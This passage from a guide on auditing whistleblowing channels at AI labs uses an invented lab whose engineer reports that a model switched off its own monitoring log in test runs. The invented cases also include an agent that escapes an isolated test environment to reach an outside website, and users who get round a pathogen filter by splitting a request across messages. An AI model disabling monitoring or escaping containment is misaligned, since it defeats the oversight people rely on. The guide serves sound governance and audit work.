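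Deleted cases may leave a gap in the numbering, such as case 31 followed by case 33. Handlers can have good reasons to delete a case, for instance if it was a test report or data protection law requires it. But Vandekerckhove points out that a company needs to keep categories and some detail, even from reports with too little information to investigate, so that it can recognise trends. When handlers delete a case, they should therefore keep its number, date, category, the reason for the deletion and the name of the person who approved it.

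Merged cases are harder to assess. Combining two reports about the same faulty test can save work and reveal a pattern, but the second report may contain a fact missing from the first. The auditor checks that the combined file keeps the text of both reports and that both reporters still receive updates. If four people reported the problem, the file should show four reports, because the number of independent witnesses is evidence.

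Reopening a case can hide a delay if the system replaces the original date with the reopening date. A lab that closes a case on day 29 and reopens it on day 31 might then appear to meet a 30-day target twice. A lab may also have no reopened cases because it doesn't let reporters challenge closures. Label changes need an explanation too, especially if a handler relabelled a safety concern as something else shortly before a board report was due.

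Anyone with administrator rights may be able to alter the log or switch it off, so the auditor should find out who has those rights. The auditor should also check the lab's records against a separate count, such as the hotline provider's. If the provider passed on 29 reports and the lab's system contains only 27 from the hotline, the auditor has to trace the other two.

Some concerns never enter the system because a manager, lawyer or human resources officer heard them and didn't pass them on. Fotaki and colleagues recommend recording every concern, including those that lead to no investigation, because minor ones can add up to a pattern. The auditor can ask each department that hears complaints for its own list, covering grievances, security tickets, exit interviews and letters to directors, and check whether each item appears in the case system. If an employee says in an interview that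 she warned her team lead about something, the auditor can ask her permission to look for the warning in the records.

The overlap between two lists also gives a rough idea of how many concerns are on neither. Suppose Larkfield's 12 safety concerns are the only ones in its system for the year. Interviews and departmental lists produce ten for the same year, six of which are also in the system. The system may therefore have captured about 60% of all safety concerns, which suggests a total of about 20 (12 / 0.6). The two lists together contain 16 different concerns, so about four more may exist.

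With numbers this small, the estimate is very uncertain. It also assumes that concerns in the system are no more likely than others to come up in interviews. But outspoken employees will probably raise their concerns in both places and frightened ones in neither, so the true total may well be higher.

### Interpret the substantiation rate

Companies often summarise their casework with a substantiation rate, the share of cases in which the investigator found the report wholly or partly supported. According to figures that the hotline provider NAVEX published in 2022, cited by Terracol, the rate was 50% for named reports and 39% for anonymous ones. This might be because anonymous reporters are harder to question, or because investigators try less hard when a report is anonymous.

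A company's substantiation rate depends heavily on which cases it counts. Suppose Larkfield substantiated four of the eight reports it labelled as safety concerns, found two unsupported and closed two as too vague, for a rate of 50%. Leaving out the two vague reports would raise the rate to 67% (4 of 6), while adding the four mislabelled concerns, which nobody investigated as safety matters, to the original eight would lower it to 33% (4 of 12).

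None of these figures shows how often the reporters were right. A low rate could mean that staff report possible dangers early, as the lab wants, or that investigators dismiss sound warnings. A high rate could mean that investigations are good, or that staff dare to report only what they can prove. A report can also be useful even if it is wrong. If an engineer suspects that a test was faulty and a careful repeat shows that it worked, the case is unsubstantiated, but the lab now has better evidence about its model.

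Comparing cases within the company is more informative. Suppose the accused team supplied the only expert in both of Larkfield's unsupported cases, and in none of the four substantiated ones. This pattern would arise by chance one time in 15, so it doesn't prove bias, but it is a good reason for the auditor to have an independent specialist re-examine both unsupported cases. One of them is the engineer's report that a model had switched off its logging, a report the head of research assessed himself. If the specialist can reproduce what she saw, Larkfield was wrong to find her report unsupported.

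## Trace concerns to the people who decide

An investigator can establish that a model is dangerous and still have no power to delay its release. The central test of a speak-up channel is therefore whether serious concerns reach a decision-maker. Companies tend to count a concern as escalated once someone has sent it upwards, which is too generous. It has reached a decision-maker only if it meets four conditions:

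1. The right person received it, meaning someone with authority over the decision and no personal stake in dismissing the concern.
2. That person received it in time to affect the decision.
3. Its substance was intact.
4. The person left a record of having considered it.

A line in a quarterly count, such as "model safety: 3 cases", meets at most the first. Directors can't act on a number, even if they get it before a launch, because it doesn't describe the danger. Minutes that record the number don't show that anyone considered the concerns behind it.

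Job titles don't reliably show who has authority. A chief scientist may attend every launch meeting without being able to stop a launch, so the auditor should check the committee charter or delegation that was in force at the time. A record that a document was sent doesn't prove that anyone received it, but many board portals log when a director opened a document.

Whether a concern reaches someone in time depends on the decision it affects. A warning that a director opens the evening before a launch is in time only if the director can still postpone the launch. If the model is already on sale, the company is deciding every day to keep offering it, and the auditor can measure how many days passed before anyone with authority knew of the concern.

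The record can be short, as long as it gives the decision and the reasons. The decision can also go against the reporter. Suppose directors read an engineer's warning in full, hear from a specialist who had no part in the test, and approve the release because a second safeguard covers the same danger. The channel has worked, even if the engineer still thinks the directors are wrong. The auditor would criticise the record only if the directors' reasons didn't address her warning.

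### Follow a report forwards

The US Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells prosecutors what to ask when they judge whether a company's compliance programme worked. One question is whether the company tests its hotline, "for example by tracking a report from start to finish". Others are how high in the company investigators' findings go, and whether compliance concerns have led it to stop or modify any deals. At a lab, the equivalent of a deal would be a release.

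The Department of Justice says its questions are neither a checklist nor a formula. They don't oblige a lab to trace reports, so failing to trace them is a weakness, not a breach. Cleary Gottlieb's *Significant Developments to DOJ Enforcement Priorities* reports that the department kept stressing this guidance after revising its enforcement policies.

In December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced further guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence". MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* explains that this is the Trump administration's term for AI. The announcement mentions limits on what AI agents may do, real-time monitoring and independent testing, but not hotlines. A lab's auditor should consult both documents.

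A fictitious test report can't cover the whole route to the board, because the controller has to end the test before anyone delays a release. The auditor therefore needs real cases for a forward trace, which follows a report from intake to the decision-maker and the decision:

1. Get the reporter's original words and the time of receipt from the hotline provider or the web form's server.
2. Use release and training records to list every decision that the concern could have affected, with its date. The case file may mention only one of them.
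3. For each handover, record who passed the concern on, in what words, and when the recipient opened it.
4. Identify the first recipient who had authority over one of the listed decisions.
5. Compare what that person read with the original report.
6. Look for the concern in the minutes, emails and approval forms for the decision, and check that staff carried the decision out.
7. Interview the decision-maker.

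Some traces will depend on memory. A compliance officer might say she phoned the chief executive about a report, although neither made a note. The auditor can ask the chief executive separately, but should count the case as unconfirmed even if both remember the call, because they may misremember what she told him.

### Compare the reporter's words with what directors read

At Larkfield, the invented lab, three people handled the engineer's report about the logging before a line about it appeared in the board papers. The model was due to launch on 10 April.

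| Version | Wording | What went missing |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer, 12 March | "In three of 20 runs the model switched off its monitoring log. I can't tell whether it would do this outside the test. Please don't release it until someone has repeated the runs with a separate log." | |
| Intake officer, 12 March | "Logging stopped during some test runs. Reporter wants them repeated." | Severity: the model itself stopped the logging. Request: hold the release |
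| Head of research, 16 March | "Artefact of the test. The committee has already reviewed this." | Uncertainty: the cause was in dispute. Request: repeat the runs |
| Compliance officer, in the board papers of 26 March | "Employee disagreement over test methods. Closed." | Any sign that the report was about a danger |

Each writer could defend their changes to the previous version, so the auditor should compare every version with the original and mark what was lost. Directors won't know how bad the outcome could be if the severity was dropped, or that anyone wanted a decision from them if the request for action was dropped.

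Lost uncertainty is harder to notice, because the new wording often sounds more professional. An investigator might write that two attempts failed to reproduce the fault, and someone summarizing this might write "no fault found". If the model switches off its log in 15% of runs, as the engineer's figures suggest, two attempts would both miss the fault 72% of the time (0.85 × 0.85). The investigator would need 19 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A summary can also overstate the concern, when "might" becomes "does" and a tentative report reads like an accusation.

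Whether the substance of a concern survived is partly a matter of judgment. The auditor can give the final version to a specialist who hasn't seen the original and ask what could go wrong, how sure the reporter was, and what the reporter wanted. A specialist who read only Larkfield's board papers could not have answered any of these questions about the logging.

The compliance officer could have written a good summary in about 40 words, such as: "A model due for launch on 10 April switched off its monitoring log in three of 20 test runs. The reporter does not know whether it would do so in normal use and asks the company to repeat the runs before launch." Larkfield could have attached the engineer's own text with identifying details removed, which would also suit SB 53's requirement to share the disclosure itself.

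### Ask directors what they understood

Directors may misread even an accurate paper, particularly if it is on page 140 of a long pack. The auditor should interview each director separately and ask what they remember about the concerns that were open before the launch, before showing them the paper. Useful questions include what decision they thought the paper required, what would have happened if the reporter was right, and whom they asked for more information.

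Suppose two members of Larkfield's board remember a dispute between researchers about methods, and a third remembers nothing. None of them knew that a model might have disabled its own monitoring. Their answers support the conclusion, drawn from the documents, that the concern never reached them.

Directors' answers need checking, because those who might face a lawsuit like the one against Boeing's directors have a reason to say that nobody told them. Others may claim to have understood everything to avoid seeming careless. Notes made at the time, questions sent before the meeting and the portal's log of which pages they opened are better evidence than their memories.

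The auditor should also ask whether directors ever talk to compliance staff without executives in the room. The Department of Justice tells prosecutors to ask much the same question. A compliance officer who thinks an executive has softened a summary too much can tell the directors privately, but is unlikely to do so in front of that executive.

### Work backwards from incidents

A forward trace can't find a concern that nobody recorded as a case. In a backward trace, the auditor starts from a known incident or decision and looks for earlier warnings about it. Similarly, the Department of Justice has prosecutors ask whether a company had earlier opportunities to detect misconduct, such as complaints or audit reports, and how the company explains missing them.

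The auditor should choose the events before searching for warnings, so that the choice doesn't depend on what the search finds. Three kinds of event are especially useful:

- After a serious incident, the auditor looks for anyone who had described the cause beforehand.
- After a delayed release, the auditor finds out which warning caused the delay and how it reached the decision-maker. If every useful warning came from a chance conversation with a director, the company has been lucky.
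- After a public resignation over safety, the auditor checks whether the company already had a record of the concerns that the person made public.

An employee who resigned and went public with a concern may also have reported it anonymously, so the auditor should take care to search by the subject of the concern, not by the person. If it matters whether the former employee filed a report, the auditor should ask them directly.

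For each event, the auditor sets a period and a list of search terms, then searches speak-up cases, tickets, meeting papers and the chat forums of the project involved. The terms should include the words staff used at the time. For example, people who worried about a "leaky sandbox" in June would not have written "containment failure", even if that term appeared in the incident report in September.

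If a lab's chat system deletes messages after 30 days, a search in late August won't find a warning from June. The Department of Justice asks which preservation and deletion settings employees can use on each communication channel. The auditor should ask the same question and record the answers next to the search results. Otherwise a director might take "no earlier warnings found" to mean that nobody gave one.

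On 14 August, an AI agent that Larkfield was testing reached an outside website from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. The auditor searches speak-up reports from the previous 90 days and finds one from 2 June describing network rules that let some traffic out of that environment. A handler labelled it an IT complaint, and nobody who worked on agents read it.

### Limit hindsight bias

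Hindsight bias is people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. The report of 2 June may well have read like an ordinary IT complaint at the time, even though the August incident makes the handler's label look foolish now.

The Department of Justice cautions prosecutors that misconduct does not by itself show that a compliance programme was ineffective. Similarly, a safety incident does not by itself show that a speak-up channel was ineffective. The auditor can also test whether any earlier warning stood out at the time.

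One method is to run the same search on comparable projects that had no incident. If the search finds eight network warnings before the August incident, and seven, eight and nine on three of those projects, Larkfield had no reason to expect trouble from the number of warnings alone. The auditor could then base any criticism of how the 2 June report was handled only on the report's contents, such as a precise description of the opening the agent later used.

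The auditor can also hide the outcome from reviewers. The auditor mixes the 2 June report with 11 others from the same weeks and gives all 12 to five outside specialists who don't know about the incident. Each picks the three that most deserve a decision-maker's attention. If the specialists were guessing, each would have a 25% chance of picking the 2 June report, and the chance of four or more picking it would be less than 2%. If at least four pick it, the auditor can fairly say it deserved attention in June. If only one does, the auditor should be much more cautious about blaming the handler.

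A speak-up channel has failed if a serious concern about a model never reaches the people who approve its release, even if the model later proves safe.

### Larkfield's results

Larkfield's escalation rule covers any safety concern that, if true, could change a decision to train, release or keep offering a model. Staff must send such concerns to the risk committee, a group of independent directors, in time for its next quarterly meeting. The auditor applies the rule to all 12 safety concerns from the year and finds that it covers nine. Of the other three, two were about documentation errors and one was about a model Larkfield had already withdrawn.

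Seven of the nine appeared in the committee's papers, five of those kept their substance, and three of those five have a recorded decision.

| Stage | Concerns | Share of the nine | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the escalation rule | 9 | 100% | |
| Appeared in board papers | 7 | 78% | 78% |
| Kept their substance | 5 | 56% | 71% |
| Have a recorded decision | 3 | 33% | 60% |

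At each stage, most concerns got through, but only a third got through all the stages. Larkfield's own figures looked much better because Compliance counted only cases labelled as safety concerns, and it told the board that it had escalated seven out of seven. The two concerns missing from the papers were the IT complaint of 2 June and a report about a skipped cyber test, which a handler had labelled a personnel dispute.

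The engineer's report was one of the two that lost their substance. The other had become "one report too vague to investigate". Three concerns led to a recorded decision, and investigators had substantiated all of them, so the committee never properly considered a concern that Larkfield's handlers had dismissed.

One of the three decisions also came too late. The reporter had warned that users could get round a filter against pathogen questions by splitting a request across several messages:

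- 12 April: Larkfield receives the report.
- 20 May: The investigator confirms the weakness.
- 3 June: Larkfield releases the model.
- 25 June: The risk committee receives the papers.
- 2 July: The committee restricts access to the model until staff fix the filter.

Larkfield had known about the weakness for 14 days when it released the model, and the public used the model for 29 days before the committee acted. Yet compliance had followed the escalation rule, which required only that the concern be ready for the next quarterly meeting. Two of the nine concerns (22%) met all four conditions. In one of them, the committee rejected the reporter's request for a delay and explained why, and the auditor still counts it as a success.

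The auditor could write the finding like this:

> Larkfield's policy requires staff to send the risk committee every safety concern that, if true, could change a decision to train, release or keep offering a model. Nine concerns met this test during the year. Staff left two out of the committee's papers after mislabelling them as a personnel dispute and an IT complaint, and described two others without making the danger clear to directors. The committee recorded decisions on three of the remaining five, one of them 29 days after Larkfield had released the model. Only two of the nine concerns (22%) therefore reached the committee in time, with their substance intact, and led to a recorded decision. The main causes were incorrect labels, summaries that nobody compared with the original reports, and a policy that allows staff to wait for the next quarterly meeting. Larkfield should attach the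 reporter's redacted words to each summary, notify the committee of urgent concerns between meetings, and record the committee's decisions with reasons. The committee should decide without delay whether to restrict the model released on 10 April, because no independent expert had examined the report about its logging before this audit. The auditor has not assessed whether any of Larkfield's models are safe.

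Omitting a concern from the quarterly papers would also breach SB 53 if a covered employee submitted it and it met the law's definition of a danger or violation. The auditor should report any such breach separately.

### Fast releases and quarterly papers

Quarterly papers suit a business that changes slowly. Suppose a lab sends its directors papers every 91 days, and someone reports a safety concern 21 days before a launch. If the report is equally likely to arrive at any point in the quarter, the chance that papers go out before the launch is 21 in 91, or 23%. With papers every 30 days, the chance would rise to 70%, but three in ten such launches would still go ahead before the directors heard of the concern. These figures also assume that staff can add a report to the papers on the day it arrives.

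Linking the notice to the release would help more than holding more frequent meetings. The release approval form could list every open speak-up concern about the model, and the approver would have to explain in writing why the launch should go ahead. An open concern should not block a release automatically, because anyone could then stop a launch by submitting a report.

Slow reporting can also put a company at legal risk if a concern involves a crime, such as a false statement about a model to a government customer. In March 2026 the Department of Justice issued a policy that lets companies avoid prosecution if they disclose their own misconduct, cooperate and fix the problem. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026), a company can still qualify when a whistleblower contacts the department first, but only if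 it self-reports within 120 days of receiving the whistleblower's internal report. The pathogen concern took 74 days to reach Larkfield's directors. If it had involved a crime, they would have had 46 days left to investigate, take legal advice and decide whether to disclose it.

### Warning directors before investigators finish

Some companies wait for a finding before they alert the board. Anthropic's promise of prompt notice for substantiated concerns allows this. One reason to wait is that many reports turn out to be mistaken. Early notice can also damage an innocent colleague's reputation, and directors who have already formed a view may keep it even after the investigation clears someone.

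Waiting for the investigation makes little sense, however, when it will probably end after the decision it could affect. The Larkfield engineer submitted her report 29 days before launch. If a proper investigation had taken 38 days, like the one into the pathogen filter, it would have ended nine days after launch. On the day a report arrives, the handler can compare the investigation's expected end date with the decision date and notify the directors immediately if the investigation is likely to finish too late.

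An early notice can describe the technical problem without naming anyone, and state clearly that nobody has checked it yet. It should also give the launch date, the expected end of the investigation and the options, such as a short delay or a release to fewer users. The directors can then choose between acting on incomplete evidence and knowingly accepting a risk.

Suppose only one urgent notice in ten proves right, and each takes a director 20 minutes to read and discuss. The nine false alarms would take each director three hours, which is little time to spend to learn about one dangerous model before its release. False alarms would be much more disruptive if the directors delayed a launch for each one, so they need to be able to ask for a quick independent check first.

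### Routing a concern around an executive

A lab should keep a concern away from the executive it accuses, and may also have to exclude others with a personal stake in the outcome. In 2016 the board of the British bank Barclays received an anonymous letter about a senior hire. The chief executive, Jes Staley, repeatedly tried to identify the author and involved the bank's security staff, according to *Building a whistleblowing culture*, an account of the case by the recruitment firm FD Capital. Two regulators jointly fined him £642,430. The letter had already reached the board, so the bank's mistake was leaving Staley able to act on it.

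The Larkfield engineer accused nobody, so a routing rule based on accusations would have sent her report to the head of research. The case handler should instead ask who made the disputed decision, who would gain from closing the case, and who supervises any of those people. Nobody in these three groups should assess the report, edit the summary or control the meeting agenda.

Excluding someone from a case can reveal that it exists. If the chief executive normally receives papers 1 to 12 and paper 7 is missing, he will know that the directors are discussing something without him. To avoid this, the committee can number confidential papers separately and hold a private session at every meeting, even when it has nothing to discuss. It also has to make sure that someone else can delay the release. Otherwise, a concern that bypasses the only executive with that power would reach nobody who could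 act.

The excluded executive may still know facts that would disprove the report, and an investigator can ask for those facts without showing him the reporter's words.

### Too many warnings

If a lab sent every concern to the board to avoid these failures, directors looking for warnings about a dangerous model would also have to read through personal complaints, important as these can be to the people involved. In a survey by the Chartered IIA, 59% of heads of internal audit said their organisation's whistleblowing report might include personal complaints or grievances.

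If Larkfield's risk committee spent 20 minutes of a yearly review on all 40 speak-up cases, each would get 30 seconds. If it discussed only the nine that met the escalation rule, each would get just over two minutes, which is still short for a difficult technical question. The committee could handle the simple ones in writing and keep the meeting for two or three that need a decision.

Filtering brings back the risk that handlers will discard a serious concern, so directors should be able to see the concerns they don't discuss. Larkfield could divide its directors' papers into concerns that need a decision and concerns for information, and include the redacted original of every safety concern under one of these headings. Each year an independent specialist could reread the concerns listed for information and check whether any had needed a decision.

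The auditor can check the committee's records for signs of overload, such as papers that directors received but never opened, identical minutes for very different concerns, and urgent notices that went unanswered for days. If these problems appear only when the committee receives many papers, the escalation rule may be too broad. If they appear even when it receives only two, the number of papers is not the cause.

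### The UK's whistleblowers' champion

The Financial Conduct Authority's rules in *SYSC 18 Whistleblowing* require UK banks and insurers to make one senior person, the "whistleblowers' champion", responsible for overseeing how independent and effective their whistleblowing arrangements are. The regulator expects the champion to be a non-executive director where the firm has one, and to have access to independent legal advice and enough authority and information to do the job. The champion doesn't have to handle individual reports.

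The firm must also report to its governing body at least once a year on how its whistleblowing systems work. The PRA, which supervises the financial soundness of UK banks and insurers, expects this report to include any employment tribunal cases involving whistleblowers that the firm has lost, but leaves the rest of the content to the firm. A bank could therefore truthfully write that it received 40 reports and trained 95% of its staff without revealing whether any serious concern reached a decision-maker in time. The FCA also requires firms to assess and escalate concerns effectively and to record the outcomes, so the information should exist even if the annual report omits it.

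Evidence that the model works is limited. The FCA's *Retail and Wholesale Banking* (2018) reviewed how firms had applied the rules, but the regulator now labels it historical. Linklaters' *Whistleblowing arrangements* summarises it as finding that the champion's role was working, while Pinsent Masons' *FCA highlights whistleblowing areas of improvement for FS firms* (2018) reports that firms could improve how they report on whistleblowing. The FCA was assessing its own rules, introduced two years earlier. It also said that senior managers should continuously assess how the arrangements worked in practice, according to Ridley (2018), so it did not treat the annual report as sufficient.

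The rules don't apply to AI labs, but a lab could appoint a champion voluntarily. Compliance staff would then have a named director to approach when an executive blocks a concern, and the board would have someone to ask when a warning goes missing. The champion would need a technical adviser from outside the release teams and, like an internal auditor, should not rule on individual cases.

The annual report would be more useful if it included the results of the forward and backward traces. Larkfield's champion could state that only two of nine serious concerns met all four conditions, explain where the other seven failed, and name the person responsible for fixing each problem. Directors would still need separate notice of urgent concerns, because an annual report would come too late for most launches.

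## Test whether people who speak up are penalised

A channel can pass every test of its procedures and still stop receiving reports because of what happens to one person who used it. If an engineer's warning reaches the board in time but she loses her job a month later, her colleagues may decide that she was dismissed for giving it, even if the lab had a different reason, because companies rarely explain dismissals. The auditor therefore has to track what happens to the people who made reports, as well as the reports themselves.

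### Dismissal and quieter penalties

A dismissal leaves a record of the date, the decision and usually a stated reason, but managers can also penalise someone in ways that look like ordinary management. A researcher may keep her title and salary but lose her computing budget, her place in launch reviews or her next grant of shares. At an AI lab, her shares may be worth more than her salary, so even a vague remark about them can be a serious threat.

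| Penalty | Records to compare before and after the report | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal, or pressure to resign | Termination file, exit interview, earlier warnings | Misconduct or poor work that managers had already recorded |
| Lost projects | Assignments, computing budgets, access permissions | The project ended, or the whole team moved |
| Exclusion from meetings | Calendar invitations, membership of chat channels and launch reviews | The meeting became smaller for everyone |
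| Poor reviews | Ratings, written comments and their drafts | The lab made its standards stricter for the whole team |
| Threatened equity | New grants, vesting decisions, invitations to sell shares, messages that mention any of these | The lab cut grants across the company |

### Follow reporters and witnesses for at least a year

Many of these penalties take months to appear. If someone reports a concern in March and the lab sets ratings and share grants the following February, a check after six months will miss any penalty in either. OpenAI's policy of contacting some reporters 30 to 45 days after closing a case has the same weakness. The auditor should follow each named reporter for at least a year, and for longer if that year doesn't include a full round of reviews and grants.

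Witnesses need the same attention because an investigation often depends on them, and some policies leave them out. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said its policy protected current employees from retaliation, and another said its policy protected employees and contractors. Neither selected the option "individuals who assist whistleblowers". OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) is broader. Since at least October 2024, it has prohibited retaliation against anyone for taking part in a review or investigation.

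The comparison can go as follows:

1. Whoever holds the key to the coded case files lists the named reporters and witnesses, with the date on which each first spoke up.
2. That person asks human resources for the pay, ratings, roles and departures of all staff. A request for only the reporters' records would give human resources a list of them.
3. For each reporter, the same person picks several colleagues who had a similar job, level, length of service and previous rating on that date, and who had not reported anything.
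4. The auditor receives the data without names and compares how each group fared over the following year.
5. The auditor reads the individual files of reporters who fared worse, and of some who appear to have fared well.

The auditor should compare changes, not levels. A reporter whose rating falls from excellent to good may still be above her team's average.

### Four departures among 12 reporters

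Suppose 12 of the people behind Larkfield's 40 speak-up cases gave their names, and four of those 12 left within a year of reporting. Over the same period, 18 of 150 similar colleagues left, or 12%. At that rate, Larkfield would expect one or two of the 12 reporters to leave (12 × 0.12 = 1.44).

To see how unusual four departures are, the auditor can assume that reporting made no difference, so that each reporter had a 12% chance of leaving, independently of the others. The binomial formula then gives the chance that exactly k of them leave:

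P(k leave) = C(12, k) × 0.12^k × 0.88^(12 − k)

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 12. The formula gives 0.216 for no departures, 0.353 for one, 0.265 for two and 0.120 for three. The chance of four or more is whatever remains:

P(4 or more leave) = 1 − (0.216 + 0.353 + 0.265 + 0.120) ≈ 0.046

Larkfield would therefore see four or more departures about 5% of the time if reporting made no difference. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that Larkfield retaliated. Some people may report a concern because they have already decided to leave, and others may leave because the lab ignored the danger, even though everyone treated them well. The 5% figure also depends on the comparison group. If most of the reporters test models, and 18% of the lab's other testers left that year, the chance of four or more departures rises to about 16%.

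Testing several measures also makes a false positive more likely. With four independent measures, such as pay, ratings, role and departure, there is about a 19% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level by luck alone (1 − 0.95^4). The auditor should choose the measures beforehand and report all of them.

A reassuring result would be even weaker evidence. If reporting doubled each person's chance of leaving, to 24%, four or more of the 12 would leave only about 32% of the time, so the test would miss the effect in roughly two years out of three. It would also miss a single act of retaliation in a year when few other reporters left. The auditor should therefore read the files whether or not the figures look normal.

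Larkfield's files contain a different explanation for each of the four reporters' departures. One reporter had accepted another job before she reported anything. A second left along with everyone else in his office when Larkfield closed it. The third lost her job over missed deadlines, but her manager first mentioned them nine days after her report, and two colleagues who had missed the same deadlines kept their jobs. The fourth resigned after losing his place in the launch review. His manager says the meeting had grown too large, and the invitations show that three other people lost their places on the same day.

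The auditor should report the third case to the board committee as possible retaliation and the fourth as unresolved. The auditor could also give an employment specialist the third reporter's file and several colleagues' files, with every mention of speak-up reports removed, and ask which decisions look unusually harsh.

### Reporters who stay anonymous

An auditor can't compare the careers of anonymous reporters. Instead, the case handler can write to a reporter's mailbox after three, six and 12 months to ask whether anyone has treated her, or a colleague, worse since the report. The question should allow a short answer, since details could identify her. The auditor can also use the mailbox to offer her an interview through the outside hotline provider.

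Attempts to find out who sent a report leave records. The auditor can check whether anyone searched login records, badge data or document histories after the report arrived, and whether managers discussed who might have written it. If a manager suspected someone, the auditor should examine what happened to that person afterwards, whether or not they wrote the report.

Anonymity can also make retaliation harder to prove, because the lab may say it didn't know who reported the concern. A lab could let a reporter leave her name in a sealed, dated record with an outside lawyer, who would open it only at her request. The record would prove that she wrote the report, but she would still need evidence that her manager knew or suspected it.

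### What SB 53 requires the employer to prove

An employee who sues under section 1107.1 must first show that her protected disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in what the lab did to her (the "preponderance of the evidence" standard). The disclosure need not have been the only reason or the main one.

The burden of proof then moves to the lab. According to the text on FindLaw, the lab must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. This standard is higher than a preponderance, and courts commonly explain it as meaning that a claim must be highly probable. If the evidence makes it 60% likely that Larkfield would have dismissed an engineer anyway, Larkfield would win under the preponderance standard but should lose under this one.

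A lab can seldom meet that burden with reasons it writes down afterwards. It needs to keep:

- notes of the employee's conduct or performance from before the disclosure, with their original time stamps;
- the names of everyone who influenced the decision, and what each knew about the disclosure;
- the rule she allegedly broke, in the version then in force, and proof that she had received it;
- records of how the lab treated others who did the same thing;
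- for layoffs, the selection criteria and every draft of the list, so that an auditor can see who added a name and when.

An employee can also ask a court for a temporary injunction before the case ends. The court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, and it can grant the injunction if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. The injunction does not stop the lab from disciplining the employee for unrelated conduct.

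These rules apply to covered employees who make the disclosures that section 1107.1 protects. The auditor can use the same list of records for all reporters, but should report missing evidence as a weakness. Only a court can decide whether the lab has met its burden.

A company's policy may protect staff less than it appears to. AIWI warns that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they explicitly grant them and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. It also cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal law. That figure doesn't show that reporting internally is more dangerous, because if 95% of whistleblowers report internally and everyone faces the same risk, internal whistleblowers will account for 95% of the cases.

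### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. It was unclear at the time what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner was on the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

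In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said he had written a memo criticising OpenAI's security, shared it with some board members after a security incident, and then received a warning from human resources. He said that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him the memo was a major reason. He described the alleged leak as a brainstorming document about safety and security, which he said he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive material. OpenAI told the New York Times in July that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

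An auditor with access to the termination file might settle whether the memo played a part. If the people who dismissed him wrote that they fired him rather than warning him because of the memo, then raising a concern with directors contributed to his dismissal, even if the outside disclosure also broke a rule. If they discussed only the document he sent outside, the auditor would next check whether colleagues had shared similar drafts without punishment. The auditor would need to judge the case by the internal rules of early 2024, because SB 53 and the policy OpenAI published in October 2024 came later.

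### The three safety researchers

More evidence is public about OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, which the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026. The Journal's later account, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes a leak investigation. On 1 September, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's security team later questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team suspected them of passing information about model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company. Some of their Signal chats with him used disappearing messages. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

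The researchers say they never received a written explanation, and each describes a different reason:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports.
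- Balesni had argued that AI companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says he sent Greenblatt a version of his proposal without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it.
- Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which it had given her for recruiting. She says she had asked the IT department to remove the access, opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

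All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that staff can't tell what is allowed if conduct that was normal one month leads to dismissal the next.

OpenAI says it found violations of clear policies. In the statement printed by Financial Express, it said it had never dismissed an employee for raising concerns and remained "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. It told the Journal that it had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that using the app wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's email access itself. OpenAI has not published the evidence for what it calls a wider breach of trust, so outsiders can't assess the most serious part of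 its case.

The timing is ambiguous too. All three had posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. He lost his job within weeks, which could suggest retaliation, but the post is also evidence that OpenAI tolerated open criticism, at least until then.

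Constantin (2026) reported on 31 October, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, that 20 House Democrats had asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

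### Authorities and other outsiders

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* and section 1107.1 both protect reports to the authorities and distinguish them from unauthorised disclosures to other outsiders, such as journalists, independent researchers or a contracted evaluator like METR.

An employee who sends the same document to the Attorney General and to a safety organisation could therefore be protected for the first disclosure but not the second. Neither her motive nor the organisation's expertise changes this. If the lab has authorised her to work with an outside evaluator, what she may share depends on that authorisation, not on whistleblower law.

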